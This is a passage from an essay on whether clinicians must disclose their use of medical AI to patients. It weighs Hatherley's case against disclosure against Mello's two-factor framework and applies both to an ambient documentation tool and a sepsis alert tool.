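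Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, rejects a general duty to disclose the use of AI. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) covers AI that helps doctors make decisions and does not keep learning after release. Doctors already draw on textbooks, colleagues and what they remember from lectures without telling patients, and he sees no reason to treat software differently.

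Supporters of disclosure often point to AI's risks, such as bias or unreliable predictions. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix an unsafe tool or stop using it, and that warning the patient is no substitute. He adds that disclosure could even make things worse by letting hospitals and developers claim that the patient accepted the risk. He also doubts that patients have a right to refuse any use of AI. If AI becomes part of every MRI machine, a hospital would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who object.

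He is also unpersuaded by surveys of what patients want. He argues that if patients in a homophobic society would refuse a gay doctor, that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. This is a good argument against letting surveys settle the matter, but it does not show that patients' wishes about AI are similarly unreasonable. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* argues instead that patients' stated wish to know outweighs hypothetical concerns about disclosure. It also notes that AI tools differ from a colleague's advice because they are often hard to explain and usually prompt doctors who did not ask for help.

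Mello and her colleagues would also leave many tools undisclosed, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Hatherley's main argument does not apply well to ambient documentation, which he does not discuss. Ambient documentation creates a recording of the patient and sends it to a company, which a doctor does not do by remembering a lecture.

### Applying Mello's two factors

Suppose a man at NYU Langone for a checkup plans to mention that he sometimes uses cocaine, and his doctor wants to use ambient documentation. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello breaks the two factors into smaller questions that the hospital can work through.

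The risk of physical harm depends on how likely the tool is to make an error, whether the error would reach the patient, and how bad the result would be. Ambient documentation makes mistakes, but the doctor should catch most of them when reviewing the draft, although one NYU doctor worried that colleagues would review notes less carefully. A wrong drug allergy in the record could be dangerous, but most errors would do little physical harm. The risk is fairly low and would not by itself be a strong reason to ask the patient's permission.

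The other factor is what he could do if he knew about the recording. He could refuse, and the doctor would write the note as before. He could also keep quiet about the cocaine, but that might be bad for him, since his doctor may need to know about it before prescribing. A better option is to ask the doctor to stop recording for a few minutes.

So the hospital should ask for the patient's consent, almost entirely because he has real choices. Mello seems to agree, as her slides include a sample consent for an ambient scribe, another name for this kind of tool. The physical-harm factor doesn't cover what the patient has most reason to fear, that someone will use the recording against him. In the NYU survey, 78% of patients wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

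The result is different for the same slides' hypothetical tool that scans hospital records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed alert could kill a patient, but he can do little with the knowledge that software is checking for sepsis. He depends on the hospital to have tested it, which is close to Hatherley's point. Mello and her colleagues still want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, even for tools that doctors need not discuss at the bedside.

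Mello also lists what a disclosure should contain: that the hospital uses AI, what it does, roughly how it works, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choices the patient has. This general list doesn't cover where a recording goes, which 96% of the NYU patients rated as important to their decision, or who can hear it, which 98% did. A hospital would need to add both for ambient documentation.
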